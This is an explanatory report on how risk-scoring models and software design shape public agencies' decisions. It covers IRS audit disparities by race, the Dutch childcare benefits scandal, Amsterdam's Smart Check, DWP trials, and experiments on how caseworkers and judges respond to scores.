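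By the first method, the IRS audited 1.24% of Black taxpayers and 0.43% of others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. By the second, the gap is 1.34 points. The IRS audited Black taxpayers at between 2.9 and 4.7 times the rate of others. The researchers found similar results for other years between 2010 and 2018.

In the study's main breakdown, around 70% of the gap comes from differences among EITC claimants, although that share varies a great deal with the method of calculation. Only about a fifth arises because Black taxpayers claim the credit more often and the IRS audits claimants more often. Larger errors do not explain the gap either, because the IRS still audited Black taxpayers more among claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

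### How the audit objective changes the gap

To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues needed data on errors in returns that the IRS would not normally have examined. The IRS audits a small random sample of taxpayers almost line by line for research, and the team pooled nearly 72,000 of these audits from 2010 to 2014. They ranked the EITC claimants' returns in the sample by different objectives, simulated auditing the top 1.45% (the actual audit rate for claimants), and compared the results by race.

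| How returns are chosen | Black claimants audited | Non-Black claimants audited | Average underreporting found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual IRS selection, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Predicted overclaiming of credits | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Actual overclaiming of credits | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Actual total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

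The rows based on actual errors assume perfect foresight, which no agency has, but they help separate the effect of the objective from the effect of bad predictions. In those rows, the IRS audits Black claimants more often than other claimants if it looks for overclaimed credits, and less often if it looks for all unpaid tax.

The two objectives select returns with different errors. Credits depend heavily on children, who must be related to the taxpayer and live with them for more than half the year. When returns were ranked by actual overclaimed credits, 80% of those selected had an error about a dependent. Such errors are more common on Black taxpayers' returns, possibly in part because fewer Black Americans are married and the rules prevent people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child. The largest sums of unpaid tax come mainly from people who hide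 so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and these people are disproportionately not Black.

Prediction errors widened the gap further. Perfect targeting of overclaimed credits would have produced a gap of 1.08 percentage points, compared with 1.75 for the researchers' own predictions and 1.96 in practice. Missing data may be one reason. The IRS uses birth records to check who a child's parents are, and the father's details are missing more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

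The researchers could not publish details of the confidential selection process, so the evidence linking its objective to the gap comes partly from simulation. Still, their simulated search for overclaimed credits used much the same data as the IRS and produced audit rates close to the agency's actual ones. Government documents also describe the Dependent Database as a tool for finding people who are not eligible for credits.

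The argument for keeping the existing target, overclaimed credits, is that it leads to cheap audits. Auditing an EITC return with substantial business income cost the IRS $369.70 on average, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns, which it mostly audits by post. Switching the target to total underreporting would raise the share of audited returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%, and the average cost of an audit about tenfold. Elzayn and colleagues note that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost. But a rough calculation from their averages gives around $180 found per dollar spent when the model predicts overclaimed credits, and around $30 when it predicts total underreporting. Both figures are too high, because the underreporting was measured in thorough research audits, while the costs are for ordinary ones. As with groups A and B, the choice of target depends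 on whether the agency wants more money in total or more per dollar spent.

Congress pressed for tougher checks on the EITC in a 1997 deal between House Republicans and the Clinton administration that preserved the credit's funding, but it has not told the IRS to put overclaimed credits ahead of other unpaid tax. So people with authority decided to police the credit closely, but there is no sign that anyone decided to audit Black claimants at about three times the rate of others. The racial gap only partly fits the definition of value drift, because the study shows that the gap existed for years but does not show it growing.

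### How the IRS responded

In May 2023, IRS commissioner Werfel wrote to Senator Ron Wyden that the agency was "deeply concerned" by the findings and had a team studying the causes. That September, the IRS (2023) promised substantially fewer postal audits of the EITC and similar credits. It kept the promise, starting 86,521 EITC audits in the 2024 fiscal year, down 53% from 183,607 in 2023. The Treasury's inspector general for tax reported these figures in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025).

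Fewer audits affect fewer people but don't necessarily make the selection more equal. If the IRS had halved its audit rates in 2014, it would have audited 1.5% of Black claimants and 0.52% of others, still a ratio of almost three to one. To change the ratio, it has to change which returns it picks. The agency introduced a new scoring model in 2024 and planned two pilots of machine learning. One would test machine learning against the Dependent Database at finding ineligible claims. The other would look for inflated business expenses among people claiming credits and test whether the IRS can audit those expenses by post, which would lower the cost of pursuing these errors.

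The IRS also worked with the Social Security Administration to fill in missing parental records. This helped considerably with mothers' records, but TIGTA reported that many fathers' records were still missing, more often for Black and Hispanic fathers than for white ones. In US Treasury's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024), an advisory subcommittee had also listed missing data among the causes of the gap.

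TIGTA mainly criticized the IRS for not defining success. The agency planned to estimate the race of audited taxpayers once most of the audits had closed, but it had not set a goal for reducing the racial gap or worked out how to use the results. The IRS agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year.

The IRS then lost many of the people who would do this work. Between January and May 2025, its research group lost 63 employees who worked on AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. One official said that the agency might never deploy a model for prioritising audits, because it might no longer have the staff to carry out the audits. The IRS started 30% fewer audits of individuals in fiscal 2025 than the year before, and 27% fewer of those with incomes above $400,000, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *IRS Tax Revenue Surged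 to Record High in FY 2025*. Black taxpayers probably face fewer audits in 2026 than they did in 2014, but much of that decline comes from the agency shrinking, and a later government could reverse it by hiring auditors.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

An unnecessary audit in the United States can freeze a family's tax refund for months. Being flagged in the Netherlands had much worse consequences, and the model was only one of the reasons.

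Dutch parents pay part of their childcare costs and receive a benefit towards the rest. They receive it in advance, based on estimates, and the tax authority's benefits office settles the final amount later. From the early 2010s, the office treated entitlement as all or nothing. For example, if childcare cost €12,000 and the state paid €10,000, the parents owed €2,000. If they could prove that they had paid only €1,500, the office would reclaim the full €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this reading of the law for years, and the legislation had no hardship clause.

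In 2013, Dutch television reported that gangs had brought Bulgarians to the Netherlands to claim benefits fraudulently. Parliament demanded a tougher approach, and the tax authority set up a team to pursue organised fraud, including fraud committed through childminding agencies. When the team suspected an agency, it also treated the parents who used that agency as suspects, on the working assumption that about 80% of them were guilty.

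The benefits office also began using a risk classification model trained on earlier applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It scored applications every month, and officials reviewed the highest-scoring ones by hand. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded in 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million over its handling of nationality data. According to Amnesty International, the reviewing officials got no explanation of why an application had scored highly.

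A family under review could lose its payments while officials asked for years of contracts, invoices and bank statements. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could then lead to a demand for tens of thousands of euros. If the office decided that parents had acted with intent or gross negligence, it also refused them a payment plan based on what they could afford. Many families fell into severe debt, and some lost their homes. In *The Invisible Citizen in the Digital State*, Ranchordas (2024) groups the case with Robodebt as examples of officials flagging, investigating and punishing thousands of people who had never intended to commit fraud.

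In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families who had used one childminding agency, and a lawyer inside the tax authority advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers did not follow the advice. The case became a national scandal after the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws reported on it. In October 2019 the Council of State changed its position and ruled that the office could reclaim a proportionate amount. Parliament added a hardship clause to the law in 2020.

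A parliamentary committee that questioned ministers and officials published *Unprecedented Injustice* in December 2020. It found that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government. The cabinet resigned the following month. A second, broader parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy published *Blind to People and the Law* in February 2024. It concluded that all three branches of the state had failed and that the same thing could happen again.

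The government promised recognised victims at least €30,000 each and cancelled many of their debts. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied, and the government had accepted around 40,000 of them as victims. Many of those accepted were still waiting for decisions on losses above €30,000.

### What the model did and what people did

The Dutch model affected which families came under review. Because it used nationality, a foreign parent could be more likely to face questions than a Dutch parent with a similar application. How much a family had to repay depended on the office's strict reading of the law, which the courts supported, and on a statute without a hardship clause, not on the model. Managers chose to treat whole groups of parents as suspects and to refuse payment plans, and they continued after their own lawyer warned them.

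If the office had used the same scores with proportionate recovery, a flagged family in the example would have had to answer some letters and repay a modest sum. That would still have been discrimination, but it would not have ruined anyone. If the office had chosen families at random and kept the all-or-nothing rule, it would have ruined a different mix of families. It is hard to say how many of the victims the model picked out, because the fraud team's investigations of childminding agencies led to the same demands without the model.

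In 2019 the court changed course and ruled that the law allowed proportionate recovery, although parliament had not yet amended it. The harshness had therefore been a choice between readings of the law, even though officials had presented it to parents as the only possible one. Politicians had openly asked for a hard line on fraud, so this is not a clear case of value drift. But neither parliament nor any minister had announced that a family should lose a year's benefit over a few hundred euros.

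Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, proposes testing cases like this by asking who bears the consequences when a system flags someone wrongly. Los Angeles County uses a predictive model to find people at risk of homelessness, and when the model is wrong, the county gives some help that wasn't needed. Michigan used a system called MiDAS to detect unemployment benefit fraud, and it falsely accused tens of thousands of people, who had to clear their names. Dedyaev argues that agencies move from helping people to controlling them more easily than the reverse, because they can count money saved but can't easily count crises that never happened. Michigan switched MiDAS on with one administrative decision, but undoing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. The argument is plausible, but Dedyaev chose six American cases to trace how the shift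 happens, and these can't show how often it does.

By the same test, the EITC audits put most of the burden on the claimant. The IRS does about two-thirds of them before it pays the refund, so the family waits for its money during the audit, and usually loses what it claimed if it doesn't reply.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check and the British trial

Amsterdam tried to learn from the national scandal. Its Smart Check model was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation, a job caseworkers had been doing. The city left out nationality and gender, used a model whose workings could be inspected, and measured how often the model wrongly flagged people in different groups.

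An early version of the model wrongly flagged applicants with a migration background more often than others, even though it had no data on nationality. Developers adjusted the weights of the training cases until the results looked balanced. But in a 2023 pilot with real applications, the bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation, and the city dropped it. The case shows that leaving out a sensitive characteristic does not remove its influence, and that a correction that works on old cases may fail on new ones.

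Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing AI to choose which claims to review for Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people, with staff making all the decisions, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). *DWP's Targeted Case Review*, by the Child Poverty Action Group, describes how the department already used automation and data matching to select claims for review before this test, drawing on sensitive data that could include or reveal a person's health or racial origin.

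The department assumed that about 30% of the reviewed claims would be incorrect. If that is right, about seven in ten people reviewed have claimed correctly, but they may still have to find documents and worry about losing their income. A better model could reduce the number of people in this position. But as with the 3,000 audits, the department could also use it to review more people, because finding more errors would make it easier to justify reviewing claims with lower risk scores.

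Outsiders have difficulty telling which of these is happening. In October 2026 an opposition MP, Ben Spencer, asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals had been upheld, and how the rates differed between groups protected by equality law. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". It gave no figures by group. News of the test came four weeks later. The two statements are consistent, because reviewing a claim's accuracy is not a fraud investigation and a member of staff decides what happens next. But the MP learned very little from the reply about the people a model might select.

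The department has used an earlier model since 2021 to detect false claims for advance payments of Universal Credit. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that this model is still in use and controversial, and quotes the chair of parliament's Public Accounts Committee calling on departments to be open about such tools. Ministers have publicly committed to gross savings of £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt work up to the end of 2030–31, so they have authorised the general priority of recovering money. But a savings target does not settle how many people with correct claims the department may review to reach it, or which people. Amsterdam's officials had figures on wrongful flags by group when they stopped Smart Check, and voters in Britain would need the same kind of figures to judge the new model.

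### How investigations become training data

A model that selects people for investigation also affects what the agency later knows about them. The agency learns whether a return or claim was wrong only if it investigates, so the people it investigates supply most of the examples for the next model. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Suppose two districts each have 10,000 claimants, and 10% of the claims in each are wrong. The agency happens to investigate 1,000 people in the first district and 200 in the second, and finds 100 and 20 errors. If its database counts everyone else as correct, the first district has a recorded error rate of 1% and the second 0.2%. A model trained on those records will rate claimants in the first district as five times as risky. The agency then sends more investigators there, who find more errors, and the records appear to confirm the score.

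Training only on investigated cases avoids this mistake, because the error rate among them is 10% in both districts. But it doesn't help with people the agency never investigates. If the agency stopped checking the second district, it couldn't tell if errors there doubled.

A less obvious distortion comes from what an agency counts as an error. The IRS judges its audits partly by the "no-change rate", the share that bring in no extra money. If a taxpayer does not answer the letters, the agency usually disallows the claim and records a change, as if it had found a mistake. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) warned that because the IRS uses past results to plan its audits, it could select the kinds of people who tend not to reply instead of those known to have broken the rules. IRS officials told GAO that the agency's own research found Black taxpayers less likely to respond. People with low incomes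 may also miss letters because they move often.

If 10% of claims are wrong in each of two groups, but 20% of people in the first group and 5% in the second fail to reply, the agency will record errors in 28% of audits in the first group and 14.5% in the second. The first group will look almost twice as risky, even though its claims are wrong equally often. This assumes that people who don't reply are no more likely to have made a mistake. GAO recommended that the IRS also calculate the no-change rate without the cases in which people didn't reply. The IRS agreed and said in January 2025 that it would include the separate rates in its review that June.

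The more general remedy is to investigate some people at random. Random audits show how common errors are among people the model would have ignored, and Elzayn and colleagues could compare audit objectives only because the IRS conducts such audits. But most of the people selected have probably done little or nothing wrong, and these audits are more intrusive than the usual letter. In 2014 they made up about 2% of all audits. Staff cuts also threaten the supply of data. IRS officials told GAO that with fewer audits, the agency may not have enough to train new models or update old ones, for instance after a change in tax law.

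All of this evidence comes from models that estimate a defined outcome. An agency that asks a general-purpose language model to pick out doubtful claims may never choose a target variable. The model's interpretation of "doubtful" then replaces both the target and the threshold, and that interpretation could change when the supplier updates the model. The feedback could still arise if the agency gives the model past investigations as examples. The agency can at least test the model, like any black-box model, on made-up cases, such as files that resemble groups A and B.

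## What do caseworkers do when a score appears on the screen?

Many agencies have a model score a case but leave the final decision to an official. The score then affects people only through what the official does with it, which may differ greatly from what the designers expected.

Suppose the agency with the hardship clause starts showing its officials a score that estimates the chance that each debtor can afford to repay. The regulation stays the same, and officials may still grant or refuse any waiver. An official could respond to the score in four ways.

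The caseworker could follow the score. Her decisions would then reflect the priorities of whoever chose the target variable and the threshold. The woman whose earnings reached the agency late might argue convincingly that the debt was not her fault, but that would no longer count, because the score only measures whether she can pay.

A caseworker could follow the score only when it fits what she already believed. Suppose 40 parents and 40 childless people get scores that suggest refusing. Without the scores, she would have refused 10 of the parents and 20 of the childless people. With them, she refuses 30 of the childless people but still only 10 of the parents, because she thinks the scores are wrong for the other 30. The gap between the groups grows from 10 refusals to 20, even though the tool treated them alike.

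She could still decide for herself but give more weight to whatever the tool measures. Perhaps she used to refuse a waiver only when she was 80% sure that the person could repay. Now that this question is at the top of every file, she refuses at 60%. In her decisions, a wrongful refusal used to count four times as heavily as a wrongful waiver, and now it counts one and a half times as heavily.

A caseworker could also ignore the score. Her values would stay the same, although her managers might tell parliament that a consistent tool guides the agency's decisions.

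### Do officials defer to the computer?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's advice despite warning signs from other sources, or to stop looking for them. Psychologists have documented it in aviation and health care, and critics of risk scores often worry that officials are prone to it too.

In *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) asked people in the Netherlands to act as members of a school board that could keep only two of three new teachers. Each teacher had a short written assessment from a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written assessment, so participants had to choose which evidence to trust. The researchers told some randomly chosen participants that an algorithm had produced the scores and told the others that consultants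 had.

| Participants | Dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when an algorithm gave the score | Dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher when consultants gave the score |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

In every group, more than three-quarters of participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment instead. Citizens followed the algorithm about as often as they followed the consultants, even though they were told that the score was 95% accurate. Civil servants followed the algorithm less often.

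The experiment is good evidence that people do not give a number more weight just because a computer produced it. It is weaker evidence about an official with sixty cases a week, because participants had only one decision to make and saw the evidence against the score right next to it. The two samples of citizens combined were also only large enough to detect a difference of about five percentage points, and a smaller difference would still matter in an agency that decides a million cases.

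The civil servants answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch cabinet resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. When asked for an example of a public body using algorithms, a third of them mentioned the scandal. Those who had not known that public bodies used algorithms followed the algorithm 6.9% of the time and the consultants 8.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Officials' distrust of algorithms may therefore partly reflect recent news and, if so, could fade.

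Staff in Polish job centres seem to have done the opposite. From 2014, a program with hand-coded rules sorted unemployed people into three profiles based on their answers to a set of questions. The profile determined what help they could get. Staff could change it but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, as Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz reported in *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015). Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system's legal basis.

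A low override rate does not prove automation bias. Staff may have agreed with most of the profiles, or disagreed but decided that a change wasn't worth the trouble. Either way, the designers' categories determined what help was available to an unemployed person who got the wrong profile, even though the rules left the final decision to staff.

### Advice that fits a prior view

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, their term for following advice more readily when it matches a stereotype. For some participants, they gave the lowest-scoring teacher the surname El Amrani, which is common among Dutch people of Moroccan descent. Among 792 citizens of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed her when she had that name and 8.6% when she had a typically Dutch one.

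If officials behave like this, they are a poor safeguard against a biased tool, because they would correct the errors that surprise them and let through the ones that match their own prejudices. But the evidence from this experiment is weak. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. Most of the difference also came from participants who thought they were following consultants. Among them, 12.9% dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher and 6.2% dismissed the Dutch one. With an algorithm, the figures were 11.6% and 10.6%. The civil servants dismissed the Moroccan-Dutch teacher less often than the Dutch one (5.0% against 8.3%), which the researchers attribute to the scandal.

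The evidence is stronger for a broader version of the idea, that officials favour advice that matches their professional judgment. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave 124 Dutch police officers up to three short scenarios each, 294 in all. Suspects were fleeing a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing, and a mock AI system recommended one of two places to intercept them. The researchers knew from interviews with other officers which place would seem right to the police. Cash machine robbers, for example, usually escape by motorway in fast cars.

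Officers' trust in the recommendation averaged about 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7 when it matched police intuition and 4.9 when it did not. The gap is modest, and trust was well above the middle of the scale even when the advice was counterintuitive. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were more likely to follow it.

Showing some officers a one-sentence explanation for the recommendation made no statistically significant difference to their trust. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) describes a later experiment with retired police officers and members of the public. Explanations that combined text and pictures increased the retired officers' trust in a predictive policing system but did not lead to better decisions. Neither experiment gives agencies much reason to expect that explanations will lead officials to reject bad advice and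 accept good advice.

In American courts, the prior view may concern race. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) found that judges were more likely to override a lenient recommendation for a Black defendant than for a white defendant with a similar score. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) also studied Kentucky and found that the score had no effect on the racial gap in detention after allowing for differing regional trends. Both findings can be true, because judges can treat similar defendants differently without the tool having widened the overall gap.

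Judges can also use a score to defend a decision they already wanted to make. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) describes pretrial hearings in which judges selectively invoked scores to justify punitive decisions. The judges were under pressure to get through many cases with few resources, protect the public and withstand public scrutiny. The scores may not have changed their decisions, but they gave the judges a neutral-looking justification, which makes the decisions harder for defendants to challenge.

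### When a score makes risk count for more

Suppose an official approves home improvement loans when the chance of default is below 40%. She thinks one applicant has a 30% chance of default, so she would approve the loan. Then she gets a tool that gives a more accurate estimate of 25%. But the tool has also made her more worried about defaults, and she now approves loans only when the chance is below 20%. She refuses the applicant, even though her estimate of the risk has gone down.

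Someone who compared only her decisions might conclude that the tool had made the applicant look riskier. Earlier experiments had this problem. In one, 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions, and a risk assessment made them more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a wealthier one. The judges might have changed their estimates of how dangerous the defendants were, or started to care more about danger.

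In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020), Green and Chen treated each decision as having two stages, estimating the risk and then weighing it against other considerations, such as a defendant's liberty or a loan applicant's need. They recruited 2,140 people online to decide either whether to detain defendants before trial or whether to grant government loans for home improvements. They tested whether people who perceived the same level of risk made different decisions when they had a risk assessment.

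The assessments made people's predictions more accurate but also changed how they weighed risk. In the loan task, participants became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which reduced government aid by 8.3%. In the pretrial task, they became more sensitive to increases in risk, so they were more likely to treat two defendants differently when one seemed somewhat more dangerous. This increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%.

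This experiment comes closest of them all to showing how value drift could start. The participants' instructions still allowed them to balance risk against other goals, and nobody told them to care more about risk. If a loan agency's staff reacted the same way, the agency would give less help to poor homeowners without any change to its lending policy. But the participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions, and the effects involving race and aid are fairly small. Experienced officials might react less, or they might have stronger reasons to avoid a loss that someone could later blame on them.

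Judges sometimes resist a tool's emphasis on risk. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), Stevenson and Doleac studied Virginia judges who received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. High scores led to longer sentences and low scores to shorter ones. But judges remained lenient with young defendants, who often had high scores because young people reoffend more. Courts have long been lenient with young people because they see them as less to blame. The judges kept this value, which the tool left out, so the scores did less to reduce reoffending. The judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

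### Inside the meetings of child welfare workers

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of what caseworkers said, while most studies have to infer what officials thought of a score from their decisions. In Douglas County, Colorado, teams of caseworkers met to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The county randomly gave some teams a score from 1 to 20, produced by a statistical model with 460 possible predictors. The score estimated the chance that the child would be removed from home within two years, which was 35% for a score of 20 and under 5% for scores below 9.

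The researchers analysed 41 recorded meetings, which covered 207 reports. Teams spent about 12 minutes on each report, reviewing the family's history, reading the new allegation and discussing what to do. Teams with the tool looked at the score only after this discussion, as their instructions required.

When the score supported their decision, the caseworkers said so and moved on, and the researchers never saw them question it. They found mid-range scores useless, because they had to choose between investigating and closing the case. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen also showed the predicted chance of removal. Teams could have agreed on how high that chance had to be to justify an investigation, but none did.

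When the score contradicted their judgment, the caseworkers usually looked for a fault in the tool. They said it gave too much weight to old history and to alcohol, and didn't account for the circumstances of the case. One team closed a report of suspected neglect despite a score of 19, reasoning that the child was not malnourished and had got home safely from school.

Some of these objections were sound. The model did not use the new allegation, so its score could not reflect that a parent had just injured a child, or that a family was already getting help. Others were guesses. Caseworkers thought that a parent's criminal record would raise the score, but the model did not use criminal records. They had received three hours of training on the tool, and some admitted they had not read the materials.

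Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a score changed the decision, and no statistical association between scores and decisions. The lack of association is surprising, because even caseworkers who ignored the tool would have investigated high-scoring families more often if they had been judging the same thing. The tool predicted whether the child would eventually leave home, while the caseworkers were probably judging whether this report justified an investigation now.

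The study covers one county soon after the tool's introduction. The caseworkers knew researchers were recording them, so they may have discussed cases more carefully than usual. A larger trial of the same tool found that access to scores made workers slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases. The study's 207 reports might be too few to show an effect that small.

Scores had more effect in Northampton County, where *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated 4,752 child referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who received a score along with the usual case records placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services. Little changed for children at lower risk. The study found fewer later reports of maltreatment and no evidence that racial disparities widened.

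Northampton's supervisors got the score with the case records, while Douglas County's teams saw it after they had formed a view and defended that view to their colleagues. That may explain part of the difference, though the counties also differed in their tools, their staff and the decisions researchers measured. In both places, officials paid most attention to extreme scores. A tool may therefore change what happens to the few families whose children are most likely to be taken away, even if the agency treats most families as it did before.

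### How good are the overrides?

Ignoring a score protects people only if the official's own judgment is better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied American judges who overrode an algorithm's bail recommendations. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm in these cases, and most of those did no better than picking cases at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to react less to dramatic details.

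This is a serious problem for anyone who counts on human judgment to correct a tool, but the researchers measured the overrides against the outcomes that bail is meant to prevent. By a similar standard, the Virginia judges' leniency towards young people would look like a mistake, because young people are more likely to reoffend. An override can be a bad prediction and still apply a value that the law permits. Recognizing such cases requires knowing why the judge departed from the recommendation, and a record of how often judges do so does not include their reasons.

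### Dutch inspectors and the feeling of discretion

A tool might also change an official's general way of treating people. *Automation and discretion* (de Boer and Raaphorst, 2021) surveyed 549 inspectors at the Dutch food and consumer product safety authority, who visit restaurants, farms and slaughterhouses. Of these, 82 used INSPECT, a system that applied set rules to the observations they entered and produced a verdict on whether the business had complied, sometimes with a fine. Inspectors needed a supervisor's permission to depart from the verdict.

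The survey measured three parts of an inspector's style. A legal style means applying rules strictly and stressing sanctions. An accommodating style means taking other people's opinions into account, such as how fellow inspectors apply a protocol. It does not mean being lenient. A facilitating style means explaining the rules and considering a business's circumstances.

Inspectors who used INSPECT felt they had less discretion. Their style was also more legal and accommodating than that of other inspectors, but not clearly more or less facilitating. The loss of perceived discretion did not explain the change in style, although De Boer and Raaphorst had expected it to. They suggest that the system steered inspectors directly, by showing them rules and standard procedures as they worked.

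If so, officials' priorities can become more uniform without the officials feeling that they have lost a choice. A manager who asked staff whether they still felt free to use their judgment could easily miss the change. The change would also be in the direction the authority wanted, since it had introduced INSPECT partly to make inspections more consistent.

However, the differences were small, between a third and three-fifths of a point on ten-point scales by a rough calculation from the published figures. The results for perceived discretion and the accommodating style were also not significant at the usual 5% level. The survey measured perceived discretion with a single question, about whether the authority's enforcement policy felt like a harness. It also took place at one point in time, so the inspectors who used INSPECT may have been stricter before they started using it. Nobody can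 follow them for longer, because the minister stopped the system's development in April 2019 over its cost and poor management.

### Why the same kind of tool gets different responses

Researchers have found both automation bias and its opposite, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a tool's advice even when they have evidence that the tool is more accurate than they are. Differences in working conditions explain some of this variation.

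Workload is the most obvious influence on how caseworkers use a score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) notes that people rely too much on decision aids when tasks are complex and time is short. A team of several people with 12 minutes can look for reasons why a score of 19 is wrong, but an official with a queue and no one to consult is less likely to find them, even if she is just as sceptical.

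Overriding a score also takes time. Suppose an official disagrees with the score in 12 of her 60 weekly cases, and each override takes 20 minutes because it requires a written reason and a supervisor's approval. Overriding all 12 would take four hours a week. If she can spare only one hour, she will override the score in three cases and accept it in the other nine. Her recorded acceptance rate will be 95%, although she agreed with only 80% of the scores. Polish staff and the inspectors who needed permission to depart from a verdict may have been in this position. Forms and defaults can make overriding a score faster or slower without changing the score's accuracy.

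When open disagreement is risky, some officials find other ways to get the result they want. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes research on a child welfare risk assessment tool. In a state that the researchers call "tight", some workers manipulated the tool, while others escalated cases involving families they probably would not have considered at risk on their own clinical judgment. Those families faced a more intrusive agency because the workers complied, and the manipulated scores would have hidden how often workers disagreed with the tool.

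Fear of blame can push officials toward or away from following a score. Being answerable to others reduces automation bias, according to *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, which may be one reason judges, who decide in public, override scores so often. But officials face much more blame for ignoring a high score than for ignoring a low one. If a caseworker closes a report with a score of 19 and the child is later hurt, the file will show that she disregarded a warning, whereas few people will ask why she investigated a family with a score of 2 and found nothing. One Douglas County team worried that the score would lead a supervisor to overturn its decision to close a case. In both cases where a score changed the outcome, the team had been about to close the report but decided to act on it.

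This imbalance can shift an agency's values even when officials nearly always stick to their own judgment. Suppose that caseworkers would investigate 500 of 1,000 reports without a tool. The tool gives very high scores to 40 of the reports they would close and very low scores to 40 of those they would investigate. The caseworkers change their minds about 10 reports in the first group and none in the second. They have followed the score against their own judgment in only 1% of cases, but they now investigate 510 reports. The agency is therefore treating a missed case of abuse as slightly worse, relative to a needless investigation, than it did before.

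A tool's accuracy matters less than one might expect, partly because officials rarely find out how accurate it is. The Dutch citizens were not persuaded when they were told that the teacher scores were 95% accurate. Experience of a particular case seems to matter more. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* examined a child abuse hotline whose tool sometimes displayed the wrong score because of a technical fault. Staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override them. They had other information about the family, so they could notice that the score made no sense.

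Professional standing also affects how people respond to a score. Green and Chen cite research in which judges resisted risk assessments because they disliked the idea of a tool replacing or monitoring them, and *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) documents such resistance to a sentencing tool in Pennsylvania. The Douglas County caseworkers did not object to the tool in principle. Eiermann and colleagues suggest this may be because caseworkers have shorter careers and a weaker position than judges. The same score could therefore have little effect on an agency's most secure staff and a large effect on new employees who are afraid of making a mistake.

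Almost all of this evidence concerns scores, profiles and one-line recommendations, and it only partly applies to the language models in use in 2026. The Douglas County caseworkers' best reason for rejecting a score was that the tool had not read the report, but a language model can read it. An official who disagrees with the model would have to search the file for what it had missed or misunderstood, which takes longer than dismissing a score of 12 as neutral.

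## How do forms, defaults and time limits favour some values over others?

A regulation may let an official either grant or refuse a waiver, while the software makes one choice much quicker than the other. Suppose the benefits agency's program now proposes an outcome for each request. The official can accept the proposal with one click, but to reject it she has to write a justification and get her supervisor's approval.

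### Thirty cases a day

Say she works 420 minutes a day. Reading a file takes 12 minutes and accepting the proposal takes one, so a case where she agrees with the program takes 13. Rejecting a proposal adds another 10.

| Daily quota | Minutes left after reading and clicking | Rejections she has time for |
|---|---|---|
| 28 cases | 56 | 5 |
| 30 cases | 30 | 3 |
| 32 cases | 4 | 0 |

If she disagrees with the program in six of her 30 cases, she has time to act on only three. A manager who raises the quota to 32 adds less than 7% to her work, but leaves her no time to reject anything. The manager may never have thought about waivers. She could make time for the other three rejections by spending one minute less on each of the 30 files, but she would then be more likely to miss the details that show a proposal is wrong.

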